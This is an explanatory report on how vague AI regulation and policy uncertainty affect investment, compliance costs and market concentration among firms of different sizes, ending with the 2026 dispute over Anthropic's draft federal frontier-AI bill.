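If uncertainty reduces investment by large and small firms equally, it has no obvious effect on concentration. *Firm Size and the Impact of Profit-Margin Uncertainty on Investment* (Ghosal and Loungani, 1996) covers 252 American manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1991. It found that investment fell when future profits became more uncertain in industries made up mostly of small firms, while the effect in all other industries was close to zero or even positive. A later version, *The Differential Impact of Uncertainty on Investment in Small and Large Businesses* (Ghosal and Loungani, 2000), reports that uncertainty reduced investment overall, and substantially more in small-firm industries.

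Ghosal and Loungani think credit may explain this. Uncertainty makes it harder for lenders to judge borrowers, so they lend less, and small firms have fewer other sources of money. That fits the idea that start-ups suffer because their funders can wait. But the study compares industries, not firms within an industry, so it cannot show that small firms lost ground to larger competitors. It also measures uncertainty about profits whatever the cause, including steel prices, so it does not isolate the effect of uncertain rules.

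Ghosal and Ye's findings bear more directly on concentration. They found that greater uncertainty lowers employment growth and the number of businesses, mainly among smaller ones, with weak or no effects on large businesses. The argument about vague rules also predicts a fall in the number of small businesses, although the uncertainty in their study did not necessarily come from rules.

The best evidence on start-ups comes from elections. Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies. *How Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Venture Capital?* (Tian, Wang and Ye, 2023) compares their investment in American states before close elections for governor with their investment at other times, using data on 88,362 start-ups that received venture capital between 1980 and 2022. States hold these elections in different years, so a national recession is unlikely to explain the results. The number of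 deals was 9.9 percent lower four quarters before a close election, 25.7 percent lower three quarters before, 15.3 percent lower two quarters before and 13.5 percent lower in the last quarter. The effect disappeared immediately after the election, as one would expect if investors had been waiting for the result. The number of start-ups that received their first funding followed a similar pattern.

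Venture firms that put large sums into each deal reduced their investment more than others did, since they had more to lose from a single mistake. Firms that prefer early-stage or high-technology start-ups reduced it less, and so did the venture arms of large corporations, which invest partly for strategic reasons. Most AI start-ups are high-technology companies, so the average effect probably overstates the drop in investment they face. But if ordinary venture firms retreat while corporate ones stay, start-ups come to depend more on money from large companies, which may be their suppliers or competitors, even if no start-ups close.

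Tian and colleagues found that close elections made almost no difference to how often the start-ups in their data later went public, were bought or closed. But every start-up in the data had received venture funding, so the result leaves out companies that never got any, which are the most likely to fail because of uncertainty.

Uncertainty also affects mergers, the most direct route to concentration. A 2018 study by Bonaime, Gulen and Ion, cited by Tian and colleagues, found that policy uncertainty reduces mergers and acquisitions. An acquisition is a large and nearly irreversible investment, so buyers have good reason to wait. This appears to work against concentration, because large companies buy fewer small ones.

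However, it depends on what happens to the company that nobody buys. In the earlier example of five firms, a merger of the two smallest raised the HHI from 2,250 to 2,550. If the smallest, with 10 percent of the market, cannot find a buyer and closes instead, and its customers spread over the other four in proportion to their size, the index becomes

(900 + 625 + 400 + 225) / 0.81 ≈ 2,654.

The concentration index rises more if the smallest firm closes than if it merges, and doesn't change if the firm survives on its own. Fewer mergers are therefore good for competition only when small companies have enough cash to carry on alone.

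### Uncertainty about AI itself

Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, applied the newspaper method to AI. Reyes started with 34,187 newspaper articles about AI, published up to April 2025 in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe, and kept those with at least one word from each of three lists, on AI, the economy and uncertainty. The index rose when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and when China's DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It correlates only weakly with the Baker index.

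The index measures uncertainty about AI, not about AI rules, so its name can mislead. An article can count without mentioning a law or a regulator. One about whether chatbots will replace accountants counts in full, while one on the meaning of "systemic risk" in the AI Act counts only if it also mentions jobs, growth or another economic term. One of the three events was an act of government, and the other two were new models. The data also end before California's law on frontier models came into force.

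In *Uncertainty* (2026), a policy brief on the same research, Reyes estimates what follows an unexpected rise in the index. To separate uncertainty from optimism, Reyes removed the part of the index that moves with general news about AI and the economy, and used only months with a dated AI event. After a typical rise, American wages fall by about 0.1 percent and stay down. Hours worked fall by nearly 0.2 percent and recover after about ten months. Share prices fall by about 0.3 percent, but without the separation from optimism, the estimates show them rising. Employment and industrial production hardly move.

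Reyes concludes that the option to wait is not the main mechanism here. Employers may be able to hold down wages when workers fear that a machine will soon do their jobs, and they may cut hours before they dismiss workers they have paid to train. Reyes also points out that, unlike uncertainty about an election, uncertainty about a technology does not end on a particular date, because each new model raises new questions. This fits Bernanke's condition. A company that postpones a project until it knows what AI will be able to do could wait a very long time.

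An index of uncertainty about AI rules might resemble an existing one for climate policy. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026) built an index that rises with presidential announcements on international agreements, debates in Congress and disputes over regulation. When climate policy becomes more uncertain, investment and research spending fall more at companies with greater exposure to climate change. A similar study of AI could compare, for example, companies that sell hiring software in Colorado with companies that sell it only in states without such a law. It would still measure doubt about whether rules are coming more than doubt about their wording, unless the researchers could separate news articles about what a legislature might do from those about what an existing law means.

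### Why frontier developers may not wait

Frontier developers make the largest irreversible investments in the AI industry, so on this theory alone they should value the option to wait more than anyone else. But a rival may enter the market while they wait. In the example at the start, suppose a rival might take the whole market during the year the company waits. If the chance of that is above 45 percent, waiting is worth less than 15, and the company should build now despite the uncertain rules.

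Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes this more precise, and adds the possibility that the product itself causes a disaster. Two players, which Tan pictures as countries such as the United States and China, are each able to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deploying costs I. The system is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth V, and the player who deployed second keeps a share S of that value. If the system is unsafe, both players suffer a loss of D, whoever deployed it. The player who deploys first expects

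(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the one who follows expects

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term for the disaster is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. Suppose that V is 200, π is 0.8, D is 500, I is 100 and the second player gets nothing. The first to deploy expects 160 − 100 − 100 = −40, and the other expects −100. Deploying has a negative expected payoff, but letting the rival deploy is worse by 60. If D were ten times as large, both payoffs would be far lower, but the difference would still be 60.

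With these numbers, a player prefers to go first whenever V is above I/π, which is 125. Deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 250. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", where each player deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. A larger disaster widens this region, which runs from 125 to 375 if D is 1,000 instead of 500.

Matters get worse when a player believes in its own good intentions. If it thinks its system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability only 0.7, going first has an extra benefit of 0.1 × 500 = 50, because it replaces a more dangerous deployment with a less dangerous one. The lowest V at which the player wants to go first drops from 125 to 62.5. In this version, a larger potential disaster gives a worried player more reason to hurry.

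Tan's model depends heavily on what a player expects to happen if it holds back. Both formulas assume that somebody deploys now, so they leave out the case in which both players hold back and use the time to make their systems safer. Tan leaves the value of waiting to future research. Tan also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice before a race begins. In that model, restraint by both sides can be stable if the danger outweighs the gain from going first. Tan's result therefore applies to a race already under way between players who expect each other to race.

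This result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the second player keeps a fifth of the value, V must reach 208 rather than 125 before going first is attractive, and if the two share equally, nobody gains from going first. Where several companies sell similar models and customers can switch between them, S, what the second player keeps, is well above zero. It is higher still in hiring or medical software, where a later entrant can win customers from an earlier one, so the usual calculation of the value of waiting should apply there.

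The model suggests that uncertain law plays a different role at the frontier. A penalty that falls only on the player who deploys an unsafe system affects the comparison, unlike the disaster or any other cost that falls on both players alike. In the example, a penalty of 250 raises the lowest V at which a player goes first from 125 to 187.5. If the law is so unclear that developers see only a 50% chance of having to pay, the expected penalty halves and the lowest V is about 156. An unclear penalty would then make a racing developer somewhat less careful than a clear one of the same size, without giving it any reason to wait for the law to become clearer.

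## How vague standards change compliance spending by firm size

A company that goes ahead under an unclear rule has to decide how much to spend on compliance. Economic theory gives some support to the usual claim that compliance costs small firms more, relative to their size, than large ones. It also predicts that vague rules will lead some large firms to spend too much on compliance and some small ones to spend nothing.

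### Spreading a fixed cost

If F is a company's fixed compliance cost, q its output, and v the compliance cost that each unit of output adds, then the cost per unit is

F/q + v.

A firm's compliance spending as a share of revenue is its fixed cost divided by its revenue, plus its variable cost per dollar of revenue. Only the fixed part of that share depends on the firm's size. A fixed cost of $2 million is 20 percent of revenue for a firm that sells $10 million a year and 0.02 percent for one that sells $10 billion. If the variable cost is one cent per dollar of revenue, the totals are 21 percent and 1.02 percent. Where the two firms compete on price, the small one has to absorb the difference.

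A clear rule would also require much of that $2 million. Even if the EU's AI Act were completely clear, a foreign company selling high-risk software there would have to appoint a representative, write technical documents and test its product. Vagueness adds the cost of legal opinions on what "acceptable" risk means, paperwork in case an inspector asks for it, and precautionary tests that the regulator may never require.

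Published estimates of compliance costs don't separate these extras from the rest. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might get around the AI Act, comes closest because it separates the work of understanding the Act from the engineering that follows. It cites one estimate of up to €400,000 for some systems and another of up to 17 percent of development costs. A cost of €400,000 would be nearly 7 percent of the €6 million annual revenue of the 40-person company described earlier, but negligible for a large company. A cost that is a percentage of development spending gives large firms no advantage. Understanding the law is probably close to a fixed cost, while engineering costs grow with the number of products, so the part that vagueness adds is likely to weigh more on small firms.

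### Who pays to find out what the law requires

Kaplow points out that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply in court. An agency writing a rule works out the right level of care once, whereas a standard leaves each company to work it out for itself. Suppose that defining "sufficiently representative" data for hiring software would cost an agency $5 million, and that each company would otherwise spend $100,000 on its own answer. The rule is cheaper if there are 200 companies, because the standard would cost them $20 million in total, but with 20 companies the standard would cost only $2 million. Vague wording is therefore easier to justify when it applies to a handful of frontier developers than when it applies to hundreds of companies selling hiring tools.

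Small firms may also pay more than large ones for the same guidance on what a rule requires, because they must hire consultants or build the expertise from scratch. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with tax law, which also needs interpretation but has an established profession of accountants that any firm can hire. A similar profession could develop for AI rules. A law firm that has advised one maker of hiring software should be able to advise a second for less, so part of small firms' disadvantage may fade within a few years.

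Firms also lose money when they guess wrongly what a vague standard requires. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) gives the example of a regulator that tells banks only to take due care, then decides how much capital they need after seeing what they have done. A bank that guessed too high has wasted money, and one that guessed too low must adjust at extra cost. For an AI company, the adjustment might mean collecting new data and retraining the model, which costs about the same whether the product has ten customers or ten thousand. Standards still have an advantage in the paper's model, because the regulator can infer from the banks' behaviour how expensive compliance is and set a more sensible requirement.

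Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite a study of medical devices which found that the first company to introduce a new kind of device spends about a third longer in the American approval process than later entrants, and that the delay shrinks when regulators issue objective guidance. Guidance can also change what a company has to do, so clarity may not explain the whole effect. Still, the findings suggest that the first company spends time and money settling unclear requirements, and that later entrants of any size benefit. A small company could save money by coming second, though many start-ups exist because they were first.

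### What firms of different sizes actually spend

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) found in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* that the share of the wage bill spent on compliance rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then falls, whereas the formula predicts that the share of revenue spent on compliance should fall steadily as firms grow. They scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation and combined the scores with a government survey of what about 1.2 million American workplaces paid people in each occupation from 2002 to 2014. By their narrowest definition, the average firm spends 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance. Firms with around 500 employees spend a share 47 percent greater than the smallest firms do and 18 percent greater than the largest.

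They attribute the fall mainly to economies of scale, since large firms can give the work to specialists. They attribute the rise partly to exemptions for small firms. They found no evidence that differences in how strictly agencies enforce the rules play a role. Small firms would get little help from exemptions under Europe's high-risk duties or Colorado's new law, which apply to firms of any size.

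The study covers all regulation, clear and vague, and it leaves out the cost of outside lawyers and the one-time cost of learning a new rule, both of which vagueness is likely to raise. Trebbi and colleagues consider the omission of outside lawyers minor, because industry surveys put outside advisers at 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing. But those are industry-wide averages, and a start-up with no in-house lawyer probably buys most of its legal advice from outside, so the study may understate what small firms pay.

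### A model of an uncertain standard

The calculations so far have assumed that every firm tries to comply. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) asked what a profit-seeking company does when it must act before it knows where a court will set the standard. In one of their examples, a railway must decide how much to spend on preventing sparks that may set fire to nearby fields.

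Uncertainty gives the company a reason to spend less on compliance, because it may escape a penalty even if it is careless. But it also gives the company a reason to spend more than the law is likely to demand, because each extra precaution lowers the chance that a court will find the company at fault.

A simplified version of their model makes the effect easy to calculate. A company chooses how much to spend on care, x, to minimise

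x + D[1 − Φ((x − μ)/σ)].

D is the penalty for falling short, μ is the level of care the company expects the law to require, and σ measures how vague the standard is. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ((x − μ)/σ) is the probability that a level of care x is enough. Calfee and Craswell use x for harmful activity instead of care and do not assume a normal distribution, but the reasoning is the same.

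Let μ be 5. Under a clear standard, σ is zero, so a company either spends 5 or accepts the penalty. The table shows the level of spending that minimizes total cost, including the expected penalty, for companies with different amounts to lose.

| Penalty D | Clear standard | Slightly vague (σ = 0.5) | Vague (σ = 2) | Very vague (σ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
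| 10 | 5 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 13.6 |

A company that faces a penalty of 10 and a slightly vague standard spends about 6, one more than the law is expected to require. Spending only 5 would give it an even chance of falling short and an expected total cost of 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. Spending 6 cuts the chance of falling short to about 2 percent and the expected total cost to about 6.2.

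When the standard is very vague, the same company spends nothing, because each extra unit of care costs 1 but lowers its chance of a penalty by less than 10 percentage points, which saves less than 1 in expected penalties. The drop in spending is abrupt, from about 7.3 when σ is 3 to zero just above that.

The average standard is 5 in every column, so the differences come from vagueness, not strictness. Calfee and Craswell likewise show that even courts that err equally often in each direction can push companies towards too much or too little care.

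The effect of vagueness also depends on the penalty for a near miss. In the table, a company that falls slightly short pays as much as one that did nothing. If the penalty instead starts at zero and rises in step with the extra harm, Calfee and Craswell find that vagueness leads only to too little care, because narrowly missing the standard costs almost nothing. The main AI laws set maximum fines, which leaves room for small fines for small violations, so they may cause less over-compliance than the table suggests. Bad publicity works more like a fixed penalty, since headlines may not show whether a company failed narrowly or badly.

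Attitudes to risk have the opposite effect. Calfee and Craswell's model assumes that companies care only about average outcomes, but they show that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to over-comply. This could affect a founder with all their savings in one company more than a large corporation's shareholders, who can spread their money across many companies.

Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, tested these predictions in a laboratory. Participants chose how much of an activity to undertake without knowing where the legal limit would fall. They were more careful than was efficient when the limit varied a little, and less careful when it varied a lot. Even minimal variation made individual choices erratic. The pattern matches the row for a penalty of 10, but the experiment is limited evidence about firms. Baker and Raskolnikov point out in *Harmful, Harmless,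 and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that participants moved a slider and saw the payoffs as numbers and graphs. They did not have to interpret a vague phrase and could not hire a lawyer.

### Firms with little to lose

A judgment-proof firm cannot lose more than it has. If its assets are worth 4, it faces a penalty of at most 4, so it will ignore even a clear standard that costs 5 to meet, and making the standard vague doesn't change its behaviour.

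A slightly richer firm, with 6 to lose, would obey a clear standard because complying costs only 5. If the standard is slightly vague, being reasonably safe costs about 5.9, and the small remaining risk brings the total to slightly more than 6, so the firm stops complying. The same vagueness makes a firm with 100 at stake spend 6.5 instead of 5. A vague rule can therefore raise large firms' costs while small firms stop complying, which is the opposite of the usual claim.

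For example, the EU caps a small firm's fine for most high-risk violations at 3 percent of its turnover. If compliance cost €400,000, a company with turnover below about €13 million would lose less by paying the maximum fine once than by complying. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million.

Besides issuing fines, European authorities can order a non-compliant product off the market, and a company with only one product could lose its whole business. A start-up may also need to persuade customers and investors that it complies. A bank buying hiring software, for example, would probably ask for evidence, and a supplier without any would lose the sale whether or not a regulator noticed. Small companies that sell to consumers or to other small businesses are the most tempted to ignore the rule, because their customers ask fewer questions.

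A judgment-proof firm that loses this gamble may close, since the penalty the model treats as low is the loss of the whole company. Vague rules could increase concentration if enforcement closes enough small firms, even though small firms spend less on compliance than large ones. This is less likely in Colorado until 2030 because firms there have 60 days to correct most violations. A small firm can wait until the attorney general objects and then fix the problem, so its main risk is the cost of a rushed correction.

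The model also assumes that the regulator catches every violation. If it catches only three in ten, the expected penalty falls from 10 to 3, and a company would ignore even a clear standard of 5. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, argue that vagueness can help a weak regulator. Companies soon learn that they can break a clear rule if the regulator doesn't enforce it. With a vague standard, they can't tell whether the regulator is weak or their conduct was acceptable, so they may go on complying. This could matter for new regulators such as the EU's AI Office.

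Large companies can be judgment-proof too, if the harm is big enough. Kotowski and colleagues note that the threat of lawsuits would not restrain a company whose risky behaviour could cause massive harm, because it could never pay for the damage. For example, a developer with revenue just above the $500 million threshold in California's law might be unable to pay for a catastrophe that did $1 billion of damage. The law's maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer above that threshold. Neither lawsuits nor fines give a frontier developer much reason to over-comply, so its concern for its reputation probably matters more.

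### Paying for certainty

A company can also pay to reduce its uncertainty. If σ is 2 and a lawyer could tell the company where the standard will fall, the company would comply only if that cost less than the penalty. On average, the advice would save about 5.6 for a company with 100 at stake, 3.5 for one with 10, and only 0.4 for one with 4. If the advice costs 3, only the first two companies buy it. Real lawyers can only narrow the range, so these savings are upper limits.

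Even a clear rule leaves uncertainty, because a regulator can test an AI system on only a limited number of cases. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, note that a model may fail on one sample and pass on another. Suppose a rule requires hiring software to be right at least 90 percent of the time, and a product's true accuracy is 91 percent. The product would fail a 400-case test about one time in five, but would almost never fail a 10,000-case test. A start-up with few customers may not have 10,000 cases, so it must buy more data or build a product that is comfortably better than the rule requires. Replacing "appropriate accuracy" with a number would remove the legal uncertainty but leave the uncertainty from testing, which is also worse for small firms.

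Baker and Raskolnikov observe that large, well-advised corporations lobby for clearer rules, and even accept less favourable ones to get them, which would be surprising if vague rules favoured large firms. In their model, vagueness makes a company worse off if regulators pursue the worst offenders first or if fines rise with the seriousness of the violation. A vaguer standard makes the company's conduct more likely to turn out to be a serious violation, and the company gains nothing if its conduct turns out to be much better than required. But a company that needs advance permission from a cautious regulator benefits from vagueness, because a wider range of possible interpretations gives it a better chance of a lenient one.

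The lobbying shows that large companies dislike uncertainty, but not that it hurts them more than their competitors. If a vague rule costs a large company 0.01 percent of its revenue and a small rival 5 percent, both would prefer a clear rule, but the large company may still gain customers under the vague one.

A vague rule may hurt medium-sized companies most. They have too much at stake to ignore it and too little revenue to spread the cost of complying. In the table's σ = 2 column, the companies with 4 and 6 at stake spend nothing, the company with 10 spends 74 percent of the amount at stake, and the company with 100 spends about 10 percent. Trebbi and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in actual compliance spending, although they explain it by exemptions and economies of scale and did not study vagueness. If the resemblance is more than a coincidence, vague rules would do the most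 damage to growing companies that are close to challenging the leaders, and counting start-ups would not reveal that damage.

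## Who decides what a vague rule comes to mean

Vague rules usually become clearer after they take effect, as officials publish guidance, committees write technical standards, regulators choose which companies to pursue, and judges rule on disputes. Companies can try to influence each of these steps, but some cost far more than others. A company could comment on Colorado's draft rules on automated decisions by sending a letter, while a seat on a European standards committee requires years of meetings. A court ruling requires someone who can afford to litigate, and the winner's competitors benefit from the ruling without paying for it.

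### How Europe filled in "systemic risk"

The AI Act leaves the details of how companies should "assess and mitigate" systemic risk to the Code of Practice. The EU's AI Office had to have the Code ready by 2 May 2025. It invited applications in the summer of 2024, and nearly 1,000 participants joined, including model makers, smaller companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. They first met on 30 September 2024 and split into four working groups. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the groups and wrote the text.

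All participants could comment on each draft, but the Commission also invited the model makers to separate workshops with the experts, on the grounds that the Code was mainly addressed to them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, criticised this as privileged access.

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. The November draft listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The March draft made only four compulsory and moved discrimination to the risks that companies need only consider. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested that a code could not narrow a law that Parliament had passed. The final version kept the four compulsory risks but also told signatories to look for others, including risks to fundamental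 rights. Each company decides whether any other risks it finds are systemic.

The companies did not get everything they might have wanted. The final Code requires them to use independent outside evaluators. A company is exempt only if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if it has searched for an evaluator and found none.

By 1 August 2025, 26 organisations had signed the Code, including Amazon, Microsoft and France's Mistral as well as small companies such as Pleias and Lawise. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, one of the largest companies in the industry, refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, complained that the Code went far beyond the Act it was meant to clarify and created legal uncertainties for developers.

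### The capture argument, premise by premise

The idea of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company that stands to gain millions from a rule will track its details more closely than a customer who stands to lose a few dollars.

The argument has four premises when applied to vague safety rules. Officials settle what a rule means after the legislature has passed it. Taking part in that process is costly. Large firms therefore take part more than small ones. The resulting meaning suits the large firms. If all four premises hold, vague rules favour large firms even when small ones can afford to comply.

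The AI Act fits the claim that a rule's meaning is settled after enactment, since the Code and the Commission's guidelines came later and the European standards are still unfinished. California's law on frontier models fits less well, because each large developer writes its own safety framework and so can choose much of the rule's content without persuading an official.

Taking part also costs money, which burdens small firms more. If following the drafting of a code takes half of one specialist's time for ten months, at a salary of €120,000 a year, it costs €50,000. That is 0.8 percent of revenue for the 40-person company described earlier and a negligible share for a company with billions in revenue.

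The gains are unequal too. If a lenient interpretation would save an industry €10 million a year, shared in proportion to sales, a company with 20 percent of the market gains €2 million and one with 0.1 percent gains €10,000. Only the larger company has a reason to spend €50,000 seeking that interpretation. If it succeeds, the small company gets its €10,000 without paying for it. Greater participation by large firms therefore harms small ones only when they want different interpretations, for example when a large company supports an expensive test that it already runs.

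There is some evidence that companies take part more than other groups, but less evidence that large companies take part more than small ones. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the European committee on AI standards in January 2025, more than half of them from companies or consultancies. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites two 2024 studies on how the AI Act relies on standards bodies that vendors influence. Small firms can also pool their efforts through trade associations, as start-ups do through the American Innovators Network, which sponsored the founders' roundtable in New York.

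The weakest claim is that the outcome suits large firms. In the European case, narrowing the list of compulsory risks made the Code less strict for the companies it covers, but compulsory outside evaluation made it stricter. Neither change affected small firms much, because the safety chapter applies only to makers of models with systemic risk. If the large developers gained control over anything, it was how strict their own rules are, which would not keep other firms out of the market.

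Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than their market share would give them, and he did not claim that the largest firms win. When the American government rationed oil imports, for example, it gave the smallest refiners the largest quotas relative to the oil they used. Capture by an industry as a whole can therefore leave concentration unchanged or even lower it.

Burnat and Davidson describe another way companies can decide what a rule means in practice, without lobbying. In their model, a company that sells an AI system chooses how open to be to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. Regulators can punish only what they can prove, and the company controls much of the evidence. The company therefore documents only as much as its customers require and prevents less harm than would be best for society.

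In one worked example, a system would cause harm with probability 0.6 if the seller took no precautions, and preventing all of that harm would be worthwhile. When customers can't easily switch suppliers and nobody audits independently, the probability falls only to 0.37. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 0.27, and also adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The numbers are illustrative, and the model doesn't distinguish between large and small sellers. But an established supplier is more likely to have customers who can't easily leave, so it may find it easier to make "adequate" mean "well documented".

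### What political connections are worth

A company can also gain from knowing how officials think, even if it doesn't change their minds. Berchtold, Bowler and colleagues, in *Politically Connected Boards and Corporate Investment Under Policy Uncertainty*, studied 354 S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2017. They counted a board as politically connected if at least one independent director held or had held a significant government position.

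Policy uncertainty reduced investment at all of these companies, but the reduction was 71 to 73 percent smaller at those with connected boards. The study's estimates imply that when the policy uncertainty index of Baker and colleagues doubles, investment in the next quarter falls by 30 percent at a company without connections and by 9 percent at a company with them. Both figures depend on the study's statistical model, and the 30 percent is far above the 8.7 percent that Gulen and Ion estimated for a much broader set of companies, so the gap between the two groups is probably more informative than either figure.

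Former members of Congress and White House staff made no difference. The researchers traced the whole effect to directors who had served on presidential committees, such as the President's Export Council. The effect was also stronger at companies whose investments are hard to reverse.

Well-connected companies might simply be better run, so the researchers looked at what happened when a president appointed a sitting director to a committee, and when a director with committee experience had to retire because of age. Both events change a company's connections for reasons that have little to do with its investment plans, and the result held in both.

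This is evidence about information more than about capture, because the researchers think such directors help a board judge what the government will do without waiting to find out. The study also concerns policy uncertainty, not the meaning of a rule in force. Because it covers only large companies, it can't show how much start-ups lose by lacking connections. Even so, 95 of the 354 companies never had a connected director in 18 years, and a start-up with twenty employees is unlikely to have one.

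### The price of going first

Large companies also pay for some of the clarity that benefits everyone else. In the medical device study mentioned earlier, the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that pioneers waited 7.2 months longer for American approval than later entrants, or about a third longer. Stern estimated that a delay of that length costs at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

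Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device was, and waits were shorter once the regulator issued guidance. Both findings point to unsettled requirements as the main cause of the longer waits, rather than the time needed to examine new technology. Earlier studies of medicines had instead found an advantage for companies that came early, so the pattern depends on how a regulator works.

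Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers in new device markets. This fits the idea that a company short of money can't afford the longer wait, though small firms might avoid pioneering for other reasons, such as the cost of research. Unclear requirements may therefore impose costs on the pioneer, which is usually not the smallest firm, and also discourage small firms from pioneering. Whether that increases concentration depends on how much a pioneer gains from being first. Small firms lose a good deal by arriving second if customers stay with the first supplier, but if customers switch easily, small firms benefit from legal work the pioneer paid for.

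The comparison with AI works best where an official must approve a product before its sale. A maker of hiring software in Europe can instead assess its own compliance and start selling without waiting months for an answer. It may learn only later, from an inspection, that its assessment was wrong.

### The dispute over frontier legislation in 2026

The charge of regulatory capture became a national argument in the United States after a large developer proposed rules for its own industry. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for federal legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, limits on how quickly AI can be used to improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. *Top AI builders are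 telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop the next one, and government power to block training or release.

David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" because it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen). He added that such rules could not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building. Some supporters of regulation also distrust the companies' role. In the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, had already called Trump a fool for opposing regulation and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

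Sacks's argument is the fixed-cost argument, so it would apply even to a perfectly clear rule if that rule covered small companies. Whether Amodei's rules would cover them depends on the size threshold. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks as responding that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that a threshold of 10^25 training operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

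The arithmetic partly supports him. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second needs 10^10 seconds, or about 2.8 million hours, to reach that threshold. At a hypothetical rent of $2 an hour, the training run would cost about $5.6 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay. California's threshold would cost ten times as much to reach, and its heaviest duties also require $500 million in revenue. A similar revenue minimum in a federal law would answer most of Sacks's objection. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those people can download and modify, so there would be pressure to extend the rules to them for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's profits.

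The leaked draft matters for vague rules mainly because of who would interpret them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that under the draft's main test, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Outside evaluators would look for such risks, and the laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

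Under the draft bill described in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". To stop a release, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The draft would also have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

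This arrangement would suit a company that can afford auditors and litigation, and it is closer to Stigler's account than anything in Amodei's essay. Hashim also sees another motive. The Trump administration had already targeted Anthropic, and after June's export controls the company might well prefer judges to officials. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on security, and on AI that escapes containment or automates AI research, than the rival FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July.

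Anthropic first defended the draft and later retreated from parts of it. In October a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

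In December Amodei went further, saying he had not read the draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The article reports that he thought his team had exceeded its task by turning ideas into a complete document, and had written the override of state laws too broadly. He said he hadn't read it because the company was not seriously trying to pass it, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). This explanation is hard to reconcile with the October statement. But he did not abandon the company's wider position, and he now wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states may exceed, as 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reports.

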